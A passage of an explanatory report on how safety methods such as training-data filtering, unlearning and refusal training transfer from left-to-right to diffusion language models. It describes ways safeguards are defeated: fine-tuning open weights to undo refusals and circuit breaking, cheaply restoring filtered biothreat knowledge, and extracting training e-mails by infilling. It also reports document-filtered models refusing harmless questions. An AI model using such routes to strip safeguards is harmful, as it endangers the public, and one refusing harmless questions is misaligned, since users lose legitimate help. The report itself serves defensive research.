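# Which AI safety methods depend on left-to-right text generation, and what that means for research priorities

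## How language models generate text, and how a safety method can depend on the order

A language model is a neural network that computes probabilities for tokens (words and pieces of words) and generates text by choosing tokens according to those probabilities. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Diffusion language models start from masked or random tokens and refine many positions in parallel over several steps. Safety methods are techniques that keep a model from giving dangerous help or let people check what it is doing, and researchers built many of them for left-to-right models. Which of these methods depend on left-to-right order, and how should safety research prepare in case the dominant way of generating text changes?

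### One token at a time

An autoregressive model generates one token at a time, and each choice depends on the prompt and on all earlier tokens. Its mathematical basis is the chain rule of probability. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens, with $x^i$ for the token at position $i$ and $\theta$ for the weights of the network,

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i}).$$

The tokens to the left of position $i$ are its prefix, written $x^{<i}$. Training raises the probability of each token in a real text given its prefix by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the next token, $-\log p_\theta(x^i\mid x^{<i})$, summed over all positions.

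If, for simplicity, each word in "The nurse locked the medicine cabinet" is one token, the model computes a probability for "The", then for "nurse" after "The", then for "locked" after "The nurse", and so on up to "cabinet" after the other five words. The product of these six probabilities is the probability of the sentence. The model generates text in the same order, with one pass through the network for each word, and it cannot go back to change earlier words. When it chooses "nurse", it has not yet generated any of the words that follow.

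Causal attention enforces left-to-right order inside the network by letting each position draw only on itself and the positions to its left. The internal results for finished tokens therefore never change, and the software can store them in a key-value cache and reuse them at each later step.

The chain rule works in any order, so one can write the probability of the six words just as correctly from right to left, or starting with "medicine". Left to right is a choice, and an autoregressive network learns only the probabilities needed for that order, six in the case of the sentence about the nurse.

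### Many positions at once

A masked diffusion language model learns to restore tokens that have been replaced by a mask symbol. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and found it competitive overall with LLaMA3 8B, an autoregressive model of about the same size.

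The training procedure takes a clean text $x_0$, draws a mask ratio $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and hides each token independently with probability $t$. The network receives the partly masked text $x_t$ and predicts all the hidden tokens simultaneously. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden positions and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over texts, mask ratios and masks. Visible tokens contribute nothing. Each term of the sum is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token, and the factor $1/t$ weights the sum.

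Suppose that $t$ comes out as 0.5 for the sentence about the nurse and three words are masked, giving "The □ □ the medicine □". Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that the network gives "nurse" a probability of 0.2, "locked" 0.1 and "cabinet" 0.5. The three negative logarithms add up to about 4.6, and the factor $1/t$ doubles this to 9.2 to compensate for the sum covering only half of the sentence. If $t$ were one sixth, one word would be masked on average and the factor would be six. Averaged over all ratios and masks, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text. Nie and colleagues stress that the varying ratio makes LLaDA a proper generative model, unlike older masked models such as BERT, which hide a fixed share of the tokens.

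LLaDA starts with an answer that consists only of masks and fills it in over several passes, called denoising steps. For example, it might generate six tokens in three steps. In the first step, the model predicts all six tokens, and the sampler keeps two and masks the other four again. In the second, the model predicts those four again, using the two that were kept as context, and the sampler keeps two more. The third step fills in the last two. In general, when a step lowers the mask ratio from $t$ to $s$, the sampler remasks an expected fraction $s/t$ of the tokens just predicted, which here is two thirds of six, then half of four, then none. The basic version chooses at random which predictions to keep, while a variant called low-confidence remasking keeps those with the highest probability.

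In one run, the model might therefore settle on "The" and "the" first, then "medicine" and "cabinet", and finally "nurse" and "locked". Its choice of "nurse" as the subject would depend on "cabinet".

However, the model chooses each word without regard to the others chosen in the same step, so the words can clash in grammar or sense. Using more steps reduces this problem. Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems and a set of programming tasks rose as the number of steps approached the length of the answer.

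How many tokens a model settles in each pass is a separate property from where those tokens lie in the text. With six steps for six words, LLaDA would write one word per pass, as an autoregressive model does, but could still begin at the end of the sentence. A safety method that needs tokens to be generated one at a time is easier to apply to a model like LLaDA than one that needs them to be generated from left to right.

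A masked model can use any set of positions as context because the masks are random during training. Any word of a sentence may be hidden, and any selection of the remaining words may be visible. A six-word sentence has 6 × 32 = 192 combinations of target and context, compared with six for an autoregressive model. The ideal prediction for a hidden token is its true probability given the visible tokens, whatever the mask ratio, so the network does not need $t$ as an input.

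Nie and colleagues also point out that the loss is equivalent to that of an any-order autoregressive model, which applies the chain rule along every possible order $\pi$ of the positions and averages:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_\theta\big(x_0^{\pi(i)}\mid x_0^{\pi(1)},\dots,x_0^{\pi(i-1)}\big)\right].$$

Six words can be ordered in 720 ways, and left to right is only one of them, so a prefix is just one kind of context the model can be given. A user can also fix the last word, or the first and the last, and have the model fill in the rest, which is called infilling. The training also affects behaviour. LLaDA did better than GPT-4o, a widely used autoregressive model, at completing poems in reverse.

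Dream is the other open model that matters for the safety literature. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the same masked approach, but started with the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and continued training on 580 billion tokens. An autoregressive network uses its internal state at position $i$ to predict the token at position $i+1$, whereas conventional masked models predict each hidden token at its own position. Dream keeps the autoregressive one-position shift so that the new training does not disrupt what Qwen2.5 had already learned.

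### Blocks, canvases and degrees of order

Between the two procedures there is a continuum. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, cut a text into $B$ blocks and applied the chain rule to the blocks instead of the tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_\theta(x^b\mid x^{<b}),$$

where $x^b$ is block $b$ and $x^{<b}$ stands for all the blocks before it. Diffusion fills each block; the blocks follow one another from left to right. With blocks of three words, "The nurse locked" comes before "the medicine cabinet". The choice of "The" can depend on "locked" but not on "cabinet".

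A block diffusion model is an ordinary diffusion model when one block covers the whole text, and it has the autoregressive likelihood when each block is one token. Arriola and colleagues tested the one-token case on a standard corpus, where their autoregressive model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 22.88. Their diffusion model with one-token blocks at first reached 25.56, because random masking left about half of the tokens out of each loss estimate. It also reached 22.88 once they masked every token during training.

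A model with no built-in direction may still generate text partly from left to right. Nie and colleagues offer this as an option for the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA. On the school mathematics problems, this version had 12.9% accuracy when low-confidence remasking was applied over the whole answer, and 73.8% when the same rule was applied within blocks of 32 tokens, completed from left to right. The instruction data contained many end-of-text symbols as padding, and without blocks the sampler produced far too many of them. The base model, whose training data had no such padding, scored about the same either way. Two safety methods tested on LLaDA may therefore have been tested with rather different generation orders, depending on the block length each experimenter chose.

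Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma has blocks by design. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers made it by fine-tuning Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, in order to gain speed. It works on a canvas, a block of 256 positions that it refines together. Generation proceeds like this:

1. The network encodes the prompt with causal attention and stores the result in the key-value cache.
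2. The sampler fills a canvas with 256 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.
3. The network predicts a token for every position, using the cache and the whole canvas in both directions, along with a summary of its own previous predictions.
4. The sampler accepts predictions in order of certainty, beginning with the surest, until their summed uncertainty uses up a small budget. All other positions get fresh random tokens.
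5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, at most 48 times and about 12 times on average, until the predictions are confident and have stopped changing.
6. The network encodes the finished canvas with causal attention and adds it to the cache. A new canvas begins.

DiffusionGemma takes three canvases to write a 600-token answer. Token 100 can depend on token 200 because both are in the first canvas. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives this influence of later tokens on earlier ones as a reason to study the model's transparency. But token 100 cannot depend on token 300, which is in the second canvas, because the first canvas is permanently frozen before the second begins. Finished canvases therefore form a fixed prefix for later ones, but there is no such prefix within a canvas.

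DiffusionGemma also differs from LLaDA and Dream in a way that has little to do with direction. Its noise consists of random tokens instead of masks, and its training loss covers every position of the canvas. In LLaDA's standard procedure, a token is fixed once the sampler keeps it. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) confirms that in DiffusionGemma a later pass can revoke an accepted token while its canvas is still open. A safety method written for masked positions would therefore need some changes to work with DiffusionGemma, even though all three are diffusion models.

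Future models may not keep strict boundaries between blocks. *Set Diffusion* (2026), which proposes token orderings between the autoregressive and diffusion extremes, argues that rigid blocks limit parallel sampling and infilling because each must finish before the next can start. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* overlaps the denoising of neighbouring blocks, so work on one begins before the last is complete. Classifying a model as autoregressive or diffusion is therefore too coarse to show whether a given safety method applies, which depends on whether the model preserves the specific part of the order that the method relies on.

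### Four questions to put to a safety method

The test that follows is this report's own. It consists of four questions.

1. Definition: can one state the method without mentioning a prefix?
2. Loss: is its training loss a next-token likelihood?
3. Point of action: does it act at a point in generation that exists only in left-to-right models?
4. Evaluation: did its developers evaluate it only from prefixes?

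The passing answer is yes for the definition question and no for the others. A method that passes on definition, loss and point of action is order-agnostic. A method that fails on any of these three is autoregressive-specific, and using it on a diffusion model requires porting, which means rebuilding it. A method that fails only on evaluation may work well on a diffusion model, but the existing evidence doesn't show whether it does.

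The point of action is perhaps the least obvious of the four. *A2D* (2025) cites findings that simple refusal training typically affects only the first tokens of an answer. An autoregressive model always generates those tokens before the rest, but LLaDA, run without blocks, does not have to. DiffusionGemma finishes each canvas of 256 tokens before starting the next, so a check that can wait until the end of a canvas can still run before the next one begins.

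Unlearning means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer holds or reveals chosen knowledge. This definition does not depend on generation order, but the loss used to achieve it can. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reverses the usual training objective, so that training lowers the next-token likelihood of the text to forget. For "The nurse locked the medicine cabinet", this lowers six probabilities, each for a word given its prefix. A masked diffusion model can predict the same words from 192 combinations of target and context. The old loss targets six of these, and the other 186 change only as a side effect of sharing the same weights. The model may therefore still fill in "nurse" when given "The □ locked the medicine cabinet".

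The idea of unlearning carries over to masked diffusion models, but the left-to-right formula has to be replaced. In *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) restated unlearning for masked positions. For comparison, they also implemented older objectives on LLaDA and Dream, including the one that reverses the training loss.

Research on memorised training data shows most clearly what a prefix-only evaluation can miss. Experimenters usually give a model the beginning of a training text and check whether it reproduces the rest. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe that this definition of memorisation is specific to left-to-right decoding. They generalise it to any set of hidden positions, with prompting by prefix as a special case. However, they used only prefixes when comparing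 how much personal information diffusion and autoregressive models leak, so that both were tested in the same way. In this comparison, the diffusion models leaked substantially less.

Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, dropped that restriction. They fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream on known texts, revealed 50 tokens of each 100-token passage, and counted how often the model restored the other 50 exactly. The fully fine-tuned LLaDA restored 0.18% of the passages when the first 50 tokens were visible and 0.41% when 25 were visible at each end. Both shares are small, but the two tests differed only in the position of the visible tokens.

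Wang and Asokan tested whether language models would reveal e-mail addresses from their training data. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model, and LLaMA-2 7B, an autoregressive model, on 10,000 messages from the Enron company. Given only the text before each address, LLaDA completed 16.3% of the addresses and LLaMA-2 7B completed 35.9%. When Wang and Asokan masked only the address, so that LLaDA also had the text after it, LLaDA recovered 40.5%. An attacker with a redacted copy of the messages could do the same, so the first test understates LLaDA's risk of leaking addresses.

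This result shows that a test from prefixes alone could not have established that LLaDA was the safer model, but it does not show that diffusion models leak more. An attacker can also draw 16 candidate addresses from the autoregressive model and pick the one that best fits the text after the gap. LLaMA-2 reached about 50% with this method. The models had also gone through the data five times, which makes memorisation more likely than in ordinary pre-training.

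Wang and Asokan also varied the block size and found that LLaDA leaked more addresses as the blocks grew. With small blocks, its leakage was close to what one would expect from left-to-right generation. In this case, a safety property changed gradually with the generation order while the model's weights stayed the same.

### Two things that are not dependence on order

A safety method can fail on a diffusion model for reasons unconnected with direction, and the experiments do not always keep these apart.

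One such reason is that the method depends on a particular model's internals. For example, a detector fitted to one layer of one model might read that layer's activations (the numbers inside the network) and flag signs of deception. It would probably break on another autoregressive model as well, in which case its failure on LLaDA would not be evidence that it depends on order. Internals can also survive a change of order. Dream keeps the shift by one position that Qwen2.5 had learned. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) describes a method that converts an autoregressive model into a diffusion model while keeping the new model's internal states close to those of a frozen copy of the old one. A detector fitted to the old model might work on the new one with little repair, but this would have to be tested. A reasonable control is to try a safety method on a second autoregressive model first and see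 whether it fails there too.

The other reason is that a model can lose a trained behaviour when developers convert its weights for diffusion. Dream and DiffusionGemma both began as autoregressive models and then went through much more training. If a converted model complies with harmful requests that the original refused, the cause may be diffusion, or it may be the extra training, which might have weakened the refusals even if the model had stayed autoregressive.

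DiffusionGemma offers a way to separate the effect of converting a model to diffusion from the effect of how it generates text. Its weights can run in the original Gemma 4 architecture, which generates from left to right with causal attention. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the converted weights score below Gemma 4 in this mode but above DiffusionGemma's normal diffusion mode on capability benchmarks. The drop from Gemma 4 to the converted weights running left to right measures the effect of conversion, and the further drop in diffusion mode measures the effect of changing how the model generates. Researchers could measure refusals in the same three conditions. The separation would be imperfect because the developers tuned the converted weights for diffusion, and the two modes differ in attention and parallelism as well as order.

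Diffusion models trained from scratch, such as LLaDA, were not converted from an autoregressive model, so they cannot have lost good behaviour in conversion. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens with the same masked objective. But training from scratch also leaves these models without a matched autoregressive model for comparison, and a difference between LLaDA and LLaMA3 may come from the training data as easily as from the generation order. Training an autoregressive and a diffusion model with the same architecture and data would address this. The LLaDA team trained such a pair at about 1 billion parameters, but compared the two models on capabilities, and it lacked the resources to train an exact autoregressive counterpart for the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA.

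## Filtering training data

Data filtering removes unwanted text from a training corpus so that a model never learns what the text contains. It is the strongest candidate for an order-agnostic method because developers apply it before training begins, and they can use the filtered corpus to train either an autoregressive model or a diffusion model.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with the weights can remove an external safety classifier, and can often undo refusal training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset). But they would have to teach the model any dangerous knowledge that filtering had kept out of its training data.

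### The pipeline of *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering can keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. They measured this with a harmless proxy called WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology and reverse genetics. Their full pipeline has four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, lists key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects. The terms, "pathogen" among them, form a blocklist.
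2. A plain text search counts blocklist terms in every document of the corpus. Documents with fewer than two stay in.
3. The others go to ModernBERT-Large, a small classifier fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to separate proxy material from ordinary biology and general text.
4. Documents that score above a threshold leave the corpus, and the rest go back in.

The text search takes little compute and clears more than 90% of the corpus. The classifier checked only the rest, so it needed only about 0.83% of the compute used to train the language model.

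The stronger of the two filters skips the classifier and deletes every document that the blocklist catches. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of a smaller corpus used in the last phase of training. The weaker filter treats the main corpus the same way but uses the classifier in the last phase, where it removed 4.96%. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of what the blocklist alone deleted there.

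O'Brien and colleagues then trained autoregressive models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the unfiltered corpus and others on filtered versions. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, which required slightly more than one pass through the smaller, filtered corpora.

WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test without visible options, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate answer after the question. The filtered models scored at chance on this second test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking. Filtering did not lower scores on general benchmarks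 outside biology.

Circuit breaking modifies a model after pretraining. It trains small additional weight matrices so that harmful passages produce activations orthogonal to their original ones, while benign passages keep the same activations. This is meant to disrupt how the model processes harmful text.

The two methods differ most under attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

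The protection is modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes under $100 of computing time if the attacker already has suitable text. Obtaining that text may be the real obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

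### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting whole documents is an imprecise way to remove a subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as a neighbouring subject that the model should keep. The paper's document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so a document filter also lets many short medical passages through.

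The study compared two ways of filtering single tokens. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text but skips them in the training loss, so the model sees them as context but is not trained to predict them. Removal also skips them in the loss, and replaces each one with a special placeholder so that the model does not see it.

Both variants need a label for every token. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can describe, and picked out 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker activations, so that it could cover all of a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they used the labels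 to train a classifier that needs less, built on two small language models, one running left to right and the other right to left. A word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, depending on the words on either side. Their filter thus already used context from both directions, although the models they trained on the filtered text were all autoregressive.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering beat document filtering at every setting they tried with models of 521 million parameters. For the same damage to medical prediction, it did less damage to biology. The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Because loss masking acts directly on how well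 a model predicts medical text, Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models medical exam questions. On two such exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

Document filtering was less resistant to attack in their tests than in *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of the unfiltered one, and used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random vector, as the baseline. Undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times as many. The two studies differ in subject, model size, unlearning baseline and measure of recovery, so the figures do not contradict each other. But the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for deleting documents may not hold in other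 settings.

Removing a subject's tokens from the training data can also make a model better at refusing questions about that subject, though one might expect its ignorance to make it worse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that the token-filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a text is harmful.

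### The same variants under masked diffusion

No one appears to have published an experiment on filtering training data for a diffusion language model, whether by document or by token. The discussion of these models below therefore relies on reasoning, apart from one experiment on proteins.

Documents can be deleted from a diffusion model's training data in the same way as from a left-to-right model's. Of the four questions, only the one about evaluation reveals a dependence on left-to-right generation. The definition, loss and point of action don't depend on it. In the test that showed no answer options, the answer always came after the question. But LLaDA, a diffusion model, revealed far more e-mail addresses when it was also given the text after them. A fair test of a filtered diffusion model would therefore hide a key term in a technical description and leave the words on both sides visible.

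Loss masking needs a small change and may then behave differently. If $F$ is the set of flagged positions, the loss for a masked diffusion model becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H\setminus F}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\Big].$$

The sum now skips the flagged tokens, but $x_t$ still contains them whenever the random mask leaves them visible.

Suppose a filter flags "medicine" in "The nurse locked the medicine cabinet". An autoregressive model trained with loss masking uses "medicine" as context only for "cabinet". When a masked diffusion model is trained to predict any of the other five words, "medicine" is visible half the time, so the model also learns to predict "nurse" and "locked" from "medicine".

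Overall, flagged tokens serve as context equally often in autoregressive and masked diffusion models. In an autoregressive model, a flagged token at a random position is context for the tokens to its right, which on average are half of the other tokens. In a masked diffusion model, it is context for each of the other tokens half of the time. The diffusion model therefore also learns to use a flagged token to predict the tokens on its left, which the autoregressive loss never trains.

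Models can also use such links when the word order changes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin et al., 2026) examines why masked diffusion models that have learned "A is B" handle the reversed query better than autoregressive models do. For a one-layer model, it proves that learning to restore A from a visible B strengthens an association from B to A that does not depend on the tokens' positions, so the model can also use it when a prompt puts B first. Experiments on LLaDA and Dream were consistent with this explanation.

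If B is a flagged term and A is an unflagged word before it, a diffusion model trained with loss masking could thus still learn to predict the words around B from B itself, whether they come before or after it. Jeon and colleagues' result does not show that the model would learn to produce B, and the masked loss does not train it to do so at flagged positions. If the filter flags a whole dangerous phrase, the unflagged words around it should reveal little. The leak matters more when the filter flags only the technical noun and misses the instruction around it.

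Removal prevents this because the flagged token is never visible to the model. For LLaDA or Dream, a developer could keep flagged positions permanently masked and leave them out of the loss. The extra masks should do little harm in principle, because the ideal prediction depends only on which tokens are visible. DiffusionGemma has no mask symbol, so removal would need a new placeholder or a permanent random token. Removal was the more robust of the two token-level variants in autoregressive models, and it looks like the safer one to adapt to diffusion models.

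Converted models such as Dream learn from two corpora, one during the original training and one during conversion. If a developer filtered only the first, the model could learn the removed material during conversion. If one thousandth of Dream's 580 billion conversion tokens were unwanted text, that would be 580 million tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest fine-tuning attack. Text spread thinly through other material may teach less than concentrated fine-tuning, but a developer who relies on filtering has to filter both corpora.

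The closest experiment is by Maiwald and colleagues on ESM-2, a family of models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids. Like LLaDA, these models learn to restore hidden parts of a sequence from the visible parts on both sides, but they do not generate text, and their older BERT-style objective does not cover LLaDA's full range of mask ratios. Maiwald and colleagues trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data.

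Filtering also worked under this masked objective, making the models worse at restoring viral proteins while leaving their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. One test correlated the models' rankings of mutation effects with laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On all other proteins, it rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it. The effect of filtering therefore grew with scale, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, on which the unfiltered models were also strongest.

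Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time at the largest model size. The trend is more encouraging than the amount, because the share of the original training needed for recovery rose with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it fell. Nothing in these results suggests that filtering needs left-to-right training. They support the view that document filtering transfers to diffusion models, but leave open whether token-level filtering does, because Maiwald and colleagues removed whole proteins.

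### Knowledge in the prompt and harms without missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models answered well when given the abstract, but models with circuit breaking often failed even then. Circuit breaking can therefore limit the use of supplied information where filtering doesn't, while filtering holds up better under fine-tuning. Combining the two also protected better than filtering alone against prompts with worked examples and attacks on the model's activations. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

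This limit should apply equally to diffusion models, because it does not depend on generation order. The remedy, circuit breaking, might need to be adapted. The same passage produces different activations in LLaDA depending on which tokens are masked, so circuit breaking would have to cover partly masked passages as well as complete ones.

Filtering also does little against harms that do not depend on rare facts. In earlier experiments, Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text. After safety training, their filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues, who discuss these experiments, propose that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a tendency to insult people or comply with bad requests needs no precise knowledge and can arise from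 many sources. A model may even need some exposure to toxic text to recognise it. This explanation fits the results so far, but it is still a hypothesis.

Research on image generators supports the same conclusion. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that generators still produced some unsafe images even when the safety filter had found none in their training data. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe outputs. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, harmless fine-tuning did not restore the biology knowledge that had been filtered out.

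Developers often filter training data more narrowly than researchers do. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from its pretraining corpus. They leave filters for individual harms to future training runs.

### Labelling errors and repeated data

Every filter misses some of what it should remove. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When the researchers flipped labels at random to imitate a worse classifier, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for flagging helps because it catches more medical tokens. It also removes more harmless text, but large models can make up for much of that loss. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started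 only after 40% of training.

The leftovers could matter more for diffusion models, which get more out of repeated text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 autoregressive ones on small corpora of 25 to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 passes. For autoregressive models, earlier work had found that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text. For diffusion models, this held for up to about 100 passes. They describe the value of repetition by an effective amount of data,

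$$D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-(E-1)/R^*}\right),$$

where $U$ is the number of distinct tokens, $E$ the number of passes, and $R^*$ a fitted constant that says how slowly repetition loses its value. It is about 15 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models.

Suppose a filter misses one million tokens of dangerous text. After four passes, they are equivalent to 3.7 million fresh tokens for an autoregressive model and 4.0 million for a diffusion model. After 100 passes, the figures are about 16 million and 91 million. The formula describes whole corpora, and nobody has shown that it holds for a rare subject within one. It also doesn't account for how much each kind of model learns from fresh text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite estimates that masked diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones when they see each text only once. The missed text might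 therefore matter less for a diffusion model in a single pass over a very large corpus.

Other comparisons show the same basic pattern. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion, though autoregressive models still did better when data was plentiful. In *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the autoregressive model began to overfit after about 14,000 steps, while the diffusion model, trained on the same data, was still improving at 20,000. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports a counterexample, in which diffusion-type models learned the harder version of a synthetic task late or not at all when they saw 100,000 examples ten times instead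 of a million examples once.

Researchers disagree about whether diffusion models' advantage over autoregressive models comes from generation order. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the many token orders that random masking creates. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept the left-to-right loss and only masked random tokens in the input. Trained for 120 passes through 3 billion tokens, this model averaged 47.98% on six benchmarks, compared with 48.08% for a full diffusion model and 46.83% for ordinary autoregressive training. An autoregressive model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, averaged 51.30%. Ni and colleagues had found that added noise helps autoregressive models but cannot close the gap.

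If Gao and colleagues are right, training an autoregressive model for many passes with strong dropout would create the same problem as training a diffusion model: the model would learn more from the unwanted data that the filter missed. The number of passes and the kind of regularisation would then predict the risk better than the order of generation.

No one appears to have tested whether documents the filter misses matter more in a diffusion model than in a left-to-right one. These comparisons all measure general performance. A direct test would be to add a known number of documents on the filtered subject to a filtered corpus, train both kinds of model on it for one, four and 100 passes, and measure what each learned about that subject.

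## Removing knowledge from a trained model's weights

Developers use unlearning when filtering came too late or missed something. Its goal of changing the weights does not depend on the order in which a model generates text, but the best-known loss functions for it use left-to-right probabilities.

### Losses built on the next token

Unlearning needs two collections of examples. The forget set holds content the model should lose, and the retain set holds content it should keep. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens from the forget set, the oldest objective, gradient ascent, minimises

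$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid x,y^{<i})\Big].$$

This makes the answer less and less probable. The loss has no minimum, so training never converges, and running it too long damages the rest of the model.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

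$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. If $r$ is the ratio of the two probabilities, the gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is the multiplier. Take $\beta=0.2$ and suppose the answer has become ten billion times less probable. The multiplier is then about 0.02, and training on that answer has nearly stopped. For an answer of 20 tokens, this point comes when each token is about a third as probable as before.

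Both objectives contain $p(y\mid x)$, a product of next-token probabilities, so they fail the loss question. Lee and colleagues ported them to LLaDA and Dream by replacing each $-\log p(y\mid x)$ with the masked diffusion loss, computed on the answer with the question left visible. The same substitution works for several later objectives, so porting takes little effort.

However, porting an unlearning objective to a masked diffusion model loses the guarantee that raising the loss makes the answer less likely. The masked loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. Ordinary training lowers this bound, which forces the negative log-likelihood down too, but unlearning raises the bound, which can leave the negative log-likelihood unchanged. Since the masked loss averages over all orders of filling in the answer, it can rise because the model has become bad at some orders while remaining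 good at others. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) makes the related point that porting such an objective requires choosing how to mask, and that the model may still reveal the content under masks outside that choice.

### Activations as the target

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the baseline in Rathi and Radford's filtering experiments, contains no token probabilities at all. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives its loss, which in slightly simplified notation is

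$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}=\lVert h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2.$$

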